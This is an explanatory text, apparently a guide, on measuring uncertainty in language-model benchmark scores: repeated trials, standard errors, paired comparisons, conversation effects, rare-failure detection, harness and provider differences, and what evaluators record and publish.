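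The rate of changed answers also needs a baseline. On the planet question at a temperature of 1, two answers from fresh sessions differ 49% of the time, so a model that changed its answer after 30% of challenges would be changing it less often than expected by chance. The evaluator should also challenge both right and wrong answers, and count changes in each direction. If the evaluator challenges only wrong answers, the model can infer from a challenge that its answer was wrong. With three options, this raises a guesser's chance on the next attempt from one in three to one in two.

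### When to keep the conversation

A shared conversation is the right design when the product or the research question involves one. A test of the homework app as a tutor might include a student who writes "I think it's Neptune", because the app has to handle such messages. Tests of revision or learning from feedback also need the earlier attempt in the conversation.

In these tests, the whole conversation is one trial. To repeat it, the evaluator starts a new session and replays the conversation from the first message. Using the same prepared student messages for every model removes the variation that a simulated user adds, but prepared messages can't react to what the tutor wrote, as a real student would. The harness should save both the first and final answers so the evaluator can see whether the conversation improved the answer.

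The fair comparison for a score after feedback is the score after the same number of fresh attempts. In the invented quiz, the model gets about 35 questions wrong in a run, and 15 of those are uncertain. Asking the 35 again in fresh sessions would fix 7 or 8 of them by luck, raising the score from 65 to about 72.5. If the tutor's corrections also bring the score to 72, they have helped no more than a second attempt would have.

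## How many repetitions are needed and how to compute the uncertainty

Repeating a quiz averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. The number of runs worth doing therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate the model's score on these 100 questions or on all questions of the same kind. Extra runs keep making the first estimate more precise but soon stop improving the second.

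### Accuracy on this quiz and accuracy on similar questions

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two claims separate names in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all questions like them. A company whose model will only answer the same 100 stock questions needs benchmark accuracy, while the makers of the homework app need generalized accuracy because students will ask questions that are not in the quiz.

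Mean accuracy is a reasonable estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting error bars are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

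Keller and colleagues also recommend a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and turns the two into a chance of a right answer. In a simple version, with p as that chance:

`ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty`

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the difficulties as random draws from a larger pool of questions. Estimating how widely the difficulties vary lets the evaluator predict results on new questions.

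The researchers tested 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). The mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to plain averages, but with narrower error bars, and it separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Their results on each question were more consistent in "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, than in "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Repeating questions would help more on "Formal Fallacies".

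The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions, which the evaluator should check. A common one is that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which would fit the invented quiz badly because its questions fall into three separate groups. Neither method tests whether the quiz represents the questions students will ask.

### The variance of mean accuracy

We can compute the uncertainty of a plain average from just two numbers, the variance between questions (V_between) and the variance within questions (V_within). If p_i is the model's probability of answering question i correctly, V_between is the average squared distance of the p_i from their mean. V_within is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures the random variation in a single trial.

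Averaging K independent trials of a question divides the luck in its result by K. The averaged result for a randomly chosen question then has a variance of V_between + V_within/K. Averaging over n independently chosen questions divides this by n:

`variance = V_between/n + V_within/(n × K)`

The standard error is the square root. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and the first term disappears.

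In the invented quiz, the mean is 0.65. The 50 certain questions lie 0.35 above it, the 30 uncertain ones 0.15 below it, and the 20 impossible ones 0.65 below it:

`V_between = (50 × 0.35² + 30 × 0.15² + 20 × 0.65²) / 100 = 0.1525`

`V_within = (30 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.075`

| Trials per question | Standard error for this quiz | Standard error for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 4.8 points |
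| 3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Ten runs cut the error for this quiz by two thirds but the error for similar questions by only a sixth. More runs could not bring the error for similar questions below 3.9 points. Using the same 1,000 trials to ask 1,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.5 points.

Messing found the same pattern on MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in the overall estimate. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of trials on new questions first, then on new prompts once the questions ran out. For the invented quiz, the formula gives an error 1.5 times as large for three trials per question as for one trial each on three times as many questions.

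### Miller's recommendations

Much of current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which applied these older formulas to language model tests. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score and repeating questions until V_within/K is much smaller than V_between. In the invented quiz, five trials reduce V_within/K to a tenth of V_between, so more trials would only slightly reduce the uncertainty of a claim about similar questions.

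The right number of trials per question depends on the model and the quiz. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, which makes V_within twice as large as V_between. Two trials per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose greedy decoding makes the model always right on 15 of the 30 uncertain questions and always wrong on the other 15. Then V_within drops to zero, but V_between rises to 0.2275. The standard error for similar questions stays at 4.8 points no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the quiz, while averaging ten sampled runs lowers it to 4.0.

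By contrast, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend temperature zero with a fixed seed, where available, unless the purpose is to test a model's default settings or its creativity. They repeated a 100-question test and a 5,760-question test of compass directions up to 30 times on six models, and found that these settings generally reduced the number of runs they needed. But the settings also moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the longer test from 55% to 59%, so the steadier score no longer measured the model's default behaviour.

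### From saved answers to a standard error

An evaluator doesn't know the true p_i but can estimate both errors from the saved results. Let s_i be the share of K trials in which the model got question i right, and s the mean of these shares over n questions:

`error for similar questions = sqrt( sum of (s_i − s)² / (n × (n − 1)) )`

`error for this quiz = sqrt( sum of s_i(1 − s_i) / (K − 1) ) / n`

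The second formula needs at least two trials per question. A common mistake is to treat all the trials as independent answers to different questions. With ten runs of the invented quiz, this would give a standard error of 1.5 points. That is too small for estimating the score on similar questions, where the standard error is 4.0 points, and too large for estimating the score on this quiz alone, where it is 0.9 points.

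Many evaluators instead calculate the standard deviation of the run scores. This is valid for the error on a fixed quiz, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that it discards information. With five runs of the invented quiz, a standard error calculated from the run totals would typically be off by about a third. One calculated from the question-level results would typically be off by about 3%, because it accounts for the 70 questions that never changed.

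Blackwell and colleagues used the run totals to predict where the mean of another n runs would fall:

`prediction interval = mean ± t × s_run × sqrt(2/n)`

Here s_run is the standard deviation of the run scores, and t is a multiplier from a standard table, which is 2.26 for a 95% interval with ten runs. For the invented quiz, the interval typically extends about 2.8 points either side of the mean. It helps readers judge whether another team has reproduced a score, but it covers only the random variation from rerunning the same questions.

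One suggestion is to add runs until the interval is narrow enough, perhaps 1 point wide. Most of the models tested reached that width within four runs on the longer test, but the invented quiz would need about 230.

Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is also risky. Two runs of the invented quiz give the same total about one time in ten, and the interval then has zero width. It is safer to estimate the variance in a small pilot and fix the number of runs in advance.

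### Error bars for small quizzes

The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluators should not rely on this interval with fewer than a few hundred questions.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. At a score of 0% or 100%, the usual interval has zero width, wrongly suggesting that the result is certain. For a single model with independent questions, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. Common statistics software includes the Wilson formula. The table applies the usual and Wilson formulas to one run of a 100-question quiz.

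| Right answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 55.7 to 74.3 | 55.3 to 73.6 |
| 98 | 95.3 to 100.7 | 93.0 to 99.4 |
| 100 | 100 to 100 | 96.3 to 100 |

At 65 right answers, the choice of method makes little difference. In simulations covering true accuracies from 0 to 100%, the usual method is worst near the ends of that range. The choice therefore matters for strong models, which now score near the top of many tests.

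The Wilson formula assumes one trial per question. Repeated trials of a question form a group of related answers, and in the simulations only a Bayesian model that included this grouping worked for small grouped tests. An evaluator with several trials per question and a score near 100% should use such a model. For a score near 65% on 100 questions, the usual interval based on the s_i is good enough.

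### Runs under one prompt or several

Suppose different wordings of the system prompt shift the score on the invented quiz with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the evaluator wants the average over wordings, this adds a term to the variance. Messing divides it by the number of prompts, J. For this quiz, with K runs in total split equally among the prompts and all variances in squared points:

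`variance = 2²/J + 2.74²/K`

The unrounded error of a single run is 2.74 points. Ten runs under one prompt give a variance of 4 + 0.75, so the standard error is about 2.2 points. One run under each of ten prompts gives a variance of 0.4 + 0.75, so the standard error is about 1.1 points, half as large for the same number of runs. If the estimate is meant to cover similar questions too, the error falls only from 4.5 points to 4.0, because most of it comes from the choice of questions.

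With a single prompt, the usual calculation would report only the rerun error of 0.9 points, less than half the true figure.

This calculation assumes that a prompt changes the score on every question by the same amount. That can't be exactly true, because the score can't rise on a question the model always gets right. If a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, part of the 2-point variation comes from this particular set of questions and would shrink on a longer quiz. Messing's full formula has a separate term for such effects, divided by the number of questions as well as the number of prompts. A crossed design with repeated trials provides the data to estimate that term.

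### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same quiz, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. To use this, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of the differences. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever possible. If x_A and x_B are the two models' chances of a right answer on a question, then:

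`V_between of the difference = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)`

The covariance, Cov, is large when the same questions are hard for both models. The random variation within questions does not cancel, because each model's draws are independent of the other's, so the two values of V_within are added.

The rival model from the start of the worked example averages 67% on the invented quiz, against 65% for the first model. Suppose both are certain on the same 50 questions and uncertain on the same 30, and the rival is also uncertain on four questions that the first model never gets right. Separate sets of similar questions would make a comparison much less precise than the same questions:

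| Standard error of the gap, for similar questions | 1 trial per question | 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 6.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Same questions, paired | 4.1 | 1.6 |

In this example, repeating the questions only slightly reduces the uncertainty in each model's own score, but it greatly reduces the uncertainty in the paired gap between the models. Pairing removes nearly all the variation between questions, leaving mostly random variation between repeated answers to the same question, which averages out over more repetitions.

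The example is favourable because the two models are so alike, but Wang also found, in data on more than 100,000 model pairs, that after pairing, randomness in the answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half would need a gap of 11 points for significance without pairing or repeated trials. Either pairing or averaging over repeated trials reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

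Wang's rule of thumb for evaluators with only one trial per question is that the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. In the invented quiz, the standard error is 4.1 points for the paired gap and 4.8 points for one model's score.

Miller's formula for the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect shows how many trials to plan:

`smallest gap = 2.8 × sqrt( (V_between of the difference + V_A/K + V_B/K) / n )`

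V_A and V_B are the two models' values of V_within. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running ten trials instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Detecting the rival's 2-point lead on the invented quiz itself would take about 32 runs per model. Its 100 questions are too few to show that the lead holds for similar questions, because even unlimited runs could reliably detect only gaps of 2.7 points or more. Showing that it does would take about 500 questions with ten trials each or 3,300 questions with one. The second plan uses fewer trials, but the first may be cheaper if experts have to write the questions.

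Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same tasks. Of 16 pairs of models next to each other on the leaderboard, 4 have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the differences between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

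### Why answers in one conversation count for less

All these formulas treat the answers as independent, but answers in one conversation share a history. If a conversation contains m answers, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

`design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r`

With 20 answers per conversation and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. A hundred answers from five such conversations give about as much precision as 51 answers from fresh sessions, and a standard error of 4.8 points becomes 6.7. If all 100 answers came from one conversation with the same correlation, the design effect would be 5.95, and they would give about as much precision as 17 answers from fresh sessions.

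The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. Evaluators need to measure the correlation in their own setup, because it can be much higher. When the model in the earlier example copied its previous answer 90% of the time, the average correlation among ten answers to the same question was about 0.7.

Related questions cause the same problem even in fresh sessions. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that its standard error was 0.86 points when the versions were treated as independent and 1.62 points when they were grouped by question, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question.

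*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests whether a pilot can predict how much precision is lost when problems share a source. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics test that creates many variants of each problem template by changing details such as names and numbers. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. For programming tasks from the same software project, the correlation was about 0.04.

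With ten templates, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Estimating the effect of grouping from the same ten templates raised this to 85%, and using the correlation from a separate pilot brought it close to the intended 95%. The same difficulty applies to a quiz split among five chats, although Qiu studied groups of questions, not conversations. Five chats are too few to estimate how much scores differ between chats, and a single chat gives no information about that difference.

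Qiu also warns that the formula fits whenever a grouping explains differences in scores, whatever the cause. If one chat contains all the chemistry questions and another all the history questions, a high correlation may reflect only the difference in subject. Giving each chat a random mix of questions avoids this.

To estimate r for a chat test, the evaluator can run a pilot of many shuffled conversations and measure how much more the average score varies between conversations than between equal-sized groups of fresh-session answers. The evaluator should then calculate the final error bar with each conversation as one unit.

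### Rare failures

An average score can be precise and still miss a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in N trials is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the pass@k formula applied to failures. When p is 1%, ten trials give a chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, and a 95% chance requires 299 trials.

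The same formula shows which failure rates a perfect record can rule out. The last column below gives the highest failure rate at which a model would still have a perfect record at least 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Chance of having caught a 1% failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 78% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 95% | 1.0% |

As a shortcut, the last column is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, once there are at least 50.

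*ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (Kaltchenko and Tiwana, 2026) provides a real example of a perfect record. Kaltchenko and Tiwana designed three homework assignments in Qiskit, a software package for programming quantum computers, with features meant to make them harder to hand over to a chatbot. They gave each assignment to ChatGPT in 50 separate sessions, and all 150 final submissions ran and passed the automatic grader.

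For each assignment, 50 successes rule out failure rates above 5.8%. The 150 sessions together rule out an average failure rate above 2.0% across these three assignments. We can infer much less about other homework, because the researchers repeated the same three assignments with the same numbers each time. Even if the three were a random sample of similar assignments, three successes would still be compatible with ChatGPT failing on up to 63% of them. Kaltchenko and Tiwana accordingly make no claim about other versions or assignments.

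These limits also assume that every session followed the same procedure with the same model. The researchers kept complete records for only nine sessions and did not consistently record the model version for the rest. A session could also pass after a follow-up message. In eight of the nine sessions with complete records, the program first stopped because an optional drawing package was missing, and an extra message fixed it. The reported zero is therefore the number of sessions that still failed after help with errors.

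### Where to spend repeated safety trials

Safety tests often contain thousands of prompts, so running hundreds of trials for each would be expensive. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied where extra trials find the most failures. They gave two small models each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a test of harmful requests, five times, then 150 times in a separate run.

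| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 trials per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 trials | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 5 trials | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 150 trials | 1,554 | 290 |

Five trials were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, because the average covered so many prompts, but far too few to find the prompts that could cause a failure. Of the 4,923 prompts to which Qwen gave no unsafe replies in five trials, 790 produced at least one in the longer run.

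The researchers then trained a program to predict risky prompts from their text and the results of the five-trial run. Among prompts with no recorded failures, the 10% it ranked as riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. A simpler method, which doesn't require training a program, picked the prompts most similar in meaning to those that had already failed and did almost as well for Qwen.

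About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were still outside the top tenth, so a low ranking doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The failure rate among the selected prompts also can't be used as the overall rate, because the selection favours risky prompts.

Marking errors matter more as the number of trials grows. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies at random, a safe prompt would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 150 trials. Qwen never produced a flagged reply on 73% of the prompts, so the judge's errors cannot have been that common on most prompts. Still, some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes, so someone should read the flagged replies before counting a prompt as a failure.

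## Recording the settings and tracing a disagreement between two scores

Suppose two teams test the same open-weight model on the same 198 questions. One reports 74% and the other 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. Both describe the test only as "GPQA Diamond, high reasoning effort", so a reader can't tell whether the teams ran it differently or the gap is due to chance. The teams can usually find out if they saved every input and answer.

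### Four harnesses for the same test

GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions from the Wharton tests, is simple to run because the questions and their four options are fixed. The harness only has to add instructions and choose the sampling settings. Even so, Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, found that four public harnesses each did this differently.

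| Harness | System message | Default temperature | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | None | 0 for hosted models | Think step by step |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | 0.5 | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | 1.0 | Give the final answer as a letter |
| Groq's openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 | Give the letter on the last line |

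OpenAI's simple-evals sends the "helpful assistant" line to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a much longer system prompt to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no system prompt to reasoning models. Two models can therefore get different system prompts even when an evaluator uses the same harness and default settings for both.

Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, at high reasoning effort. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The gap between the two teams' scores could therefore be due to chance alone. However, 198 questions are too few to rule out that prompts and temperatures change scores by several points.

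Epoch AI reports that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond matched those from independent runs, which is somewhat reassuring. The choice of software matters much more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, changing the scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions) moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### An order of checks

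The teams should start with faults that they can find in their saved records, since these checks cost almost nothing.

| Order | What to check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed or cut-off responses | One team has more errors, empty answers or answers that stop mid-sentence |
| 2 | Answer extraction | Answers that name the right option count as wrong |
| 3 | Model version and provider | The score changes when only the provider changes |
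| 4 | Full text sent | The saved inputs or token counts for the same question differ |
| 5 | Sampling settings applied | Changing a setting has no effect on the answers |
| 6 | Conversation history | Input tokens rise steadily from question to question |
| 7 | Chance | Reruns of one setup differ as much as the two teams' scores |

The teams consider chance last because a gap small enough to be chance can still come partly from an error. If they stopped as soon as they saw that chance could explain the 6-point gap, they would not notice that one of them had lost 15 answers.

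### Failed and cut-off responses

Suppose both teams sent 198 requests, got 146 right answers and had 15 requests that returned nothing. Any difference between their scores would then come from how they treated the failed requests. A team that counts the failures as wrong reports 146/198, or 74%, while a team that leaves them out reports 146/183, or 80%.

How to handle a failed request depends on why it failed. If the service was too busy, the failure has nothing to do with the model, and the harness should send the request again. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so leaving out responses that ran into the token limit removes hard questions from the quiz. Retrying until a response fits favours the attempts with the shortest reasoning. It is better to raise the limit and rerun the whole quiz. But if the limit is part of the product being tested, cut-off answers should count as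 wrong.

Epoch AI found many such failures when it tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. It averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted a request as wrong if it still failed. Scores depended on the provider for every model tested, and there were several causes:

- Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send. This happened most with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
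- Some returned empty or cut-off responses that had not reached the token limit.
- Some cut responses off below their advertised limit, even when the request set a higher one.
- A few responses took longer than the ten minutes allowed.
- In rare cases, a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, so Epoch left out providers that didn't allow that many.

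Counting failures as wrong suits a comparison of providers, but it understates what the model can do. Epoch AI normally clears all errors before publishing its regular scores. It also found that providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix serving bugs over time, so a low score from a model's first weeks is worth checking again later.

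### Scoring, versions and providers

To check answer extraction, each team can run its own scoring software on the other's saved answers, which requires no new requests to the model. If the same answers get 74% from one program and 80% from the other, the scoring explains the gap. Harnesses for GPQA Diamond usually search for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B", which can miss a letter in bold type or brackets.

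Someone should also read a sample of the inputs and answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, describes in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) a test of whether language models showed racial bias when they recommended houses to buyers. Manual checks of the raw data found invented content and prompt-template failures that automated scoring had missed. A template failure can go unnoticed on a quiz too, because a model that receives a damaged question may still reply with a valid answer letter.

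Next, the teams should compare the exact model identifier, provider and dates of their runs. A short name such as "GPT-4" can refer to more than one version. If the providers differ, the teams can send the same questions with the same settings through both. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own service as a reference, but notes that this service often has weaker data security than other providers, which matters if the questions are secret.

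The type of interface can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI used its Responses interface instead of the older Chat Completions format, which many companies have copied. It also cites MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and that format on the customer service test τ-bench. Both tests involve agents taking many steps, so the effect on a multiple-choice quiz is probably smaller.

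### Inputs, settings and history

The teams can then compare the full text of one saved input, character by character. This reveals any differences in the system prompt, line breaks or option labels. With a hosted model, where the provider may add hidden text such as a date, they can compare input token counts instead.

A saved temperature or reasoning effort shows what the harness requested, which may differ from what the service applied. In Epoch AI's test, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators can check for this fault by sending 20 questions at the lowest and highest effort and comparing the reasoning token counts. If the counts are about the same, the setting probably has no effect.

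Conversation history alone could explain the whole gap, since a single earlier problem lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on these questions by about 6 points in the test by Rodionov and colleagues. Each team's input token counts would show whether it kept earlier questions in the chat.

If none of these checks finds a difference, the remaining explanation is chance. How easily chance could produce the gap depends on how many questions had different results, not just on the net gap of 12. Suppose each team did one run, and 20 questions were right only for the higher-scoring team while 8 were right only for the other. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 30 and 18, the net gap would still be 12, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Neither case is conclusive, so the teams would need more runs.

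### Swapping one setting at a time

When the records show several differences, the teams need new trials to find out which ones affect the scores. Each team should first rerun its own setup several times. If the gap between the scores disappears, it was probably due to chance, or the provider has changed something since the first runs.

If the gap remains, each team should run the other's complete setup. If the team that scored 74% gets 80% with the other team's files, the cause is in those files. If it still gets 74%, the cause is outside them, perhaps in the provider, the account settings or the hardware.

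The teams can then change one setting at a time, using the same questions and several trials per question. They should try each of the second team's settings in the first team's setup, and then do the reverse. Testing in only one direction can miss the cause when the effect of one setting depends on another.

The invented 100-question quiz shows how this happens. Suppose one team uses fresh sessions and the system prompt "Answer with one letter", and averages 65%. Another keeps the whole quiz in one chat, uses the prompt "Explain your answer, then give one letter", and averages 53%. The teams then test all four combinations:

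| System prompt | Fresh sessions | One long chat |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer with one letter." | 65 | 64 |
| "Explain your answer, then give one letter." | 64 | 53 |

From the setup that scored 65, changing only the prompt lowers the score by 1 point, and so does keeping only the chat history. An evaluator who tested these changes separately would conclude that neither matters much, and would have explained 2 of the 12 points. From the setup that scored 53, going back to the short prompt raises the score by 11 points, and so does going back to fresh sessions. An evaluator who reversed only one of the changes would therefore blame that change for most of the gap.

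In fact the large loss occurs only when both are present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the score with both changes, minus the two scores with one change, plus the score with neither:

`interaction = 53 − 64 − 64 + 65 = −10`

Without an interaction, the two 1-point losses would simply add up, and the score with both changes would be 63.

The saved answers may explain why this happens. Explanations make the chat much longer than one-letter replies do, so perhaps the model stops following the instruction at the top and often ends its answers without a letter. If so, the setup that scored 53 would have far more unreadable answers than the other three, and repeating the instruction before each question should recover most of the loss.

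An interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the random errors of four scores. If all the answers were independent, its standard error would be about 1.7 points with ten runs per combination and about 5.5 points with one. With only one run each, an apparent interaction of 10 points could still be chance. The errors will be larger for the long chats.

The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. Five settings with two versions each give 32 combinations, whereas swapping one setting at a time from each team's original setup takes only 12 setups, including the two originals. The teams can then test every combination of just the settings that changed the score from at least one of the originals. If the separate changes don't add up to the total gap, as with the 2 points out of 12 here, some of the settings probably interact.

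### What to record and what to publish

These checks are possible only if the harness saved enough during the original run. For each trial, it should save:

- the question's identifier, its position in the run, the order of its options and the run number
- the complete input, including the system prompt and any earlier messages
- the provider, the exact model version and the time
- the temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, reasoning effort and token limit in the request, and any values the service returned
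- the complete output, the reason it stopped, and the numbers of input, output and reasoning tokens
- every error and retry
- the extracted answer and the result: right, wrong, unreadable or failed

The evaluator should also keep the version of the harness and the scoring code. For the invented quiz, ten runs might produce 1,000 records, which take up very little space.

A published report can put the essentials in a short paragraph. For the invented quiz it might read:

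"Mean accuracy was 65.2% over ten runs of 100 questions. We asked each question in a new session with the system prompt 'Answer with one letter.' We used the provider's default temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 1.0, with reasoning off and a limit of 50 output tokens. We counted four unreadable answers out of 1,000 as wrong. No requests failed. The standard error of the mean is 0.9 points for these 100 questions and 4.0 points when generalizing to similar questions."

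The record of settings should also include the exact model version, provider and dates. The evaluator should publish the results for each question with this record, along with the full inputs and answers where possible. If the quiz is about weapons, the evaluator should withhold the questions and answers, because they could help someone build one, but can still publish anonymous question numbers with the result of each trial.

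### What the US draft guidance asks for

On January 30, 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to this kind of testing. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They are mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

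According to the response from Princeton University researchers, the draft recommends that evaluators document their test settings, track results over time and look for common bugs. It treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and the draft lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also notes that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format, which can shift scores randomly or in one direction.

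The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*) and advises organisations not to generalise beyond what a benchmark was meant to test. If the two teams had followed these practices, an outsider could work through most of the checks above, using the results for each question to see which ones changed and the documented settings to decide where to look for a cause.

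The January draft of NIST's AI 800-2 still appears to be the current version. Public comments closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's list of updates from the centre responsible, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shows no final version. The list does include a newer draft on measuring how much AI helps people with tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The absence of a final AI 800-2 from the list is weak evidence, since the list doesn't clearly show the January draft either. Other governments' evaluators already use that draft, and the International Network's July 2026 guide refers readers to it for advice on testing agents.

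### What published results leave out

Most published scores come with far less information than this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the minimum needed to rerun the test, which they defined as the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens, plus details such as the harness for tests of agents.

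After the researchers grouped repeated reports of the same model and measure, 96.5% of the results were missing at least one of these settings. Temperature was missing for 93.9% and the token limit for 95.6%. The remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable either, because the minimum doesn't include the system prompt, the conversation history, the seed or the number of trials.

Developers' own reports included the fewest settings. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries contained 0.0%. These figures come from Reuel and colleagues' database, which draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions. The database could be missing settings that a developer mentioned only in the text of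 a long report, so the true figure for developers may be somewhat higher.

Independent checks are also rare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. But that threshold doesn't account for chance. It would flag the two teams' scores of 74% and 80%, even though Epoch's test of gpt-oss produced the same range without any significant difference. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance.

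Published code fills some of the gaps. OpenAI's two harnesses show the prompts and default temperatures, but a particular score may have come from other settings. The number of questions may also differ from what a reader expects. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties that Epoch AI describes. A model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

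The missing details matter for safety as well as for rankings. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. The company uses such results to help decide whether a model is ready for release. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know whether both models were tested with the same prompts, settings and number of trials.

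How much a reader can reconstruct depends on what the evaluator published:

| Published information | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
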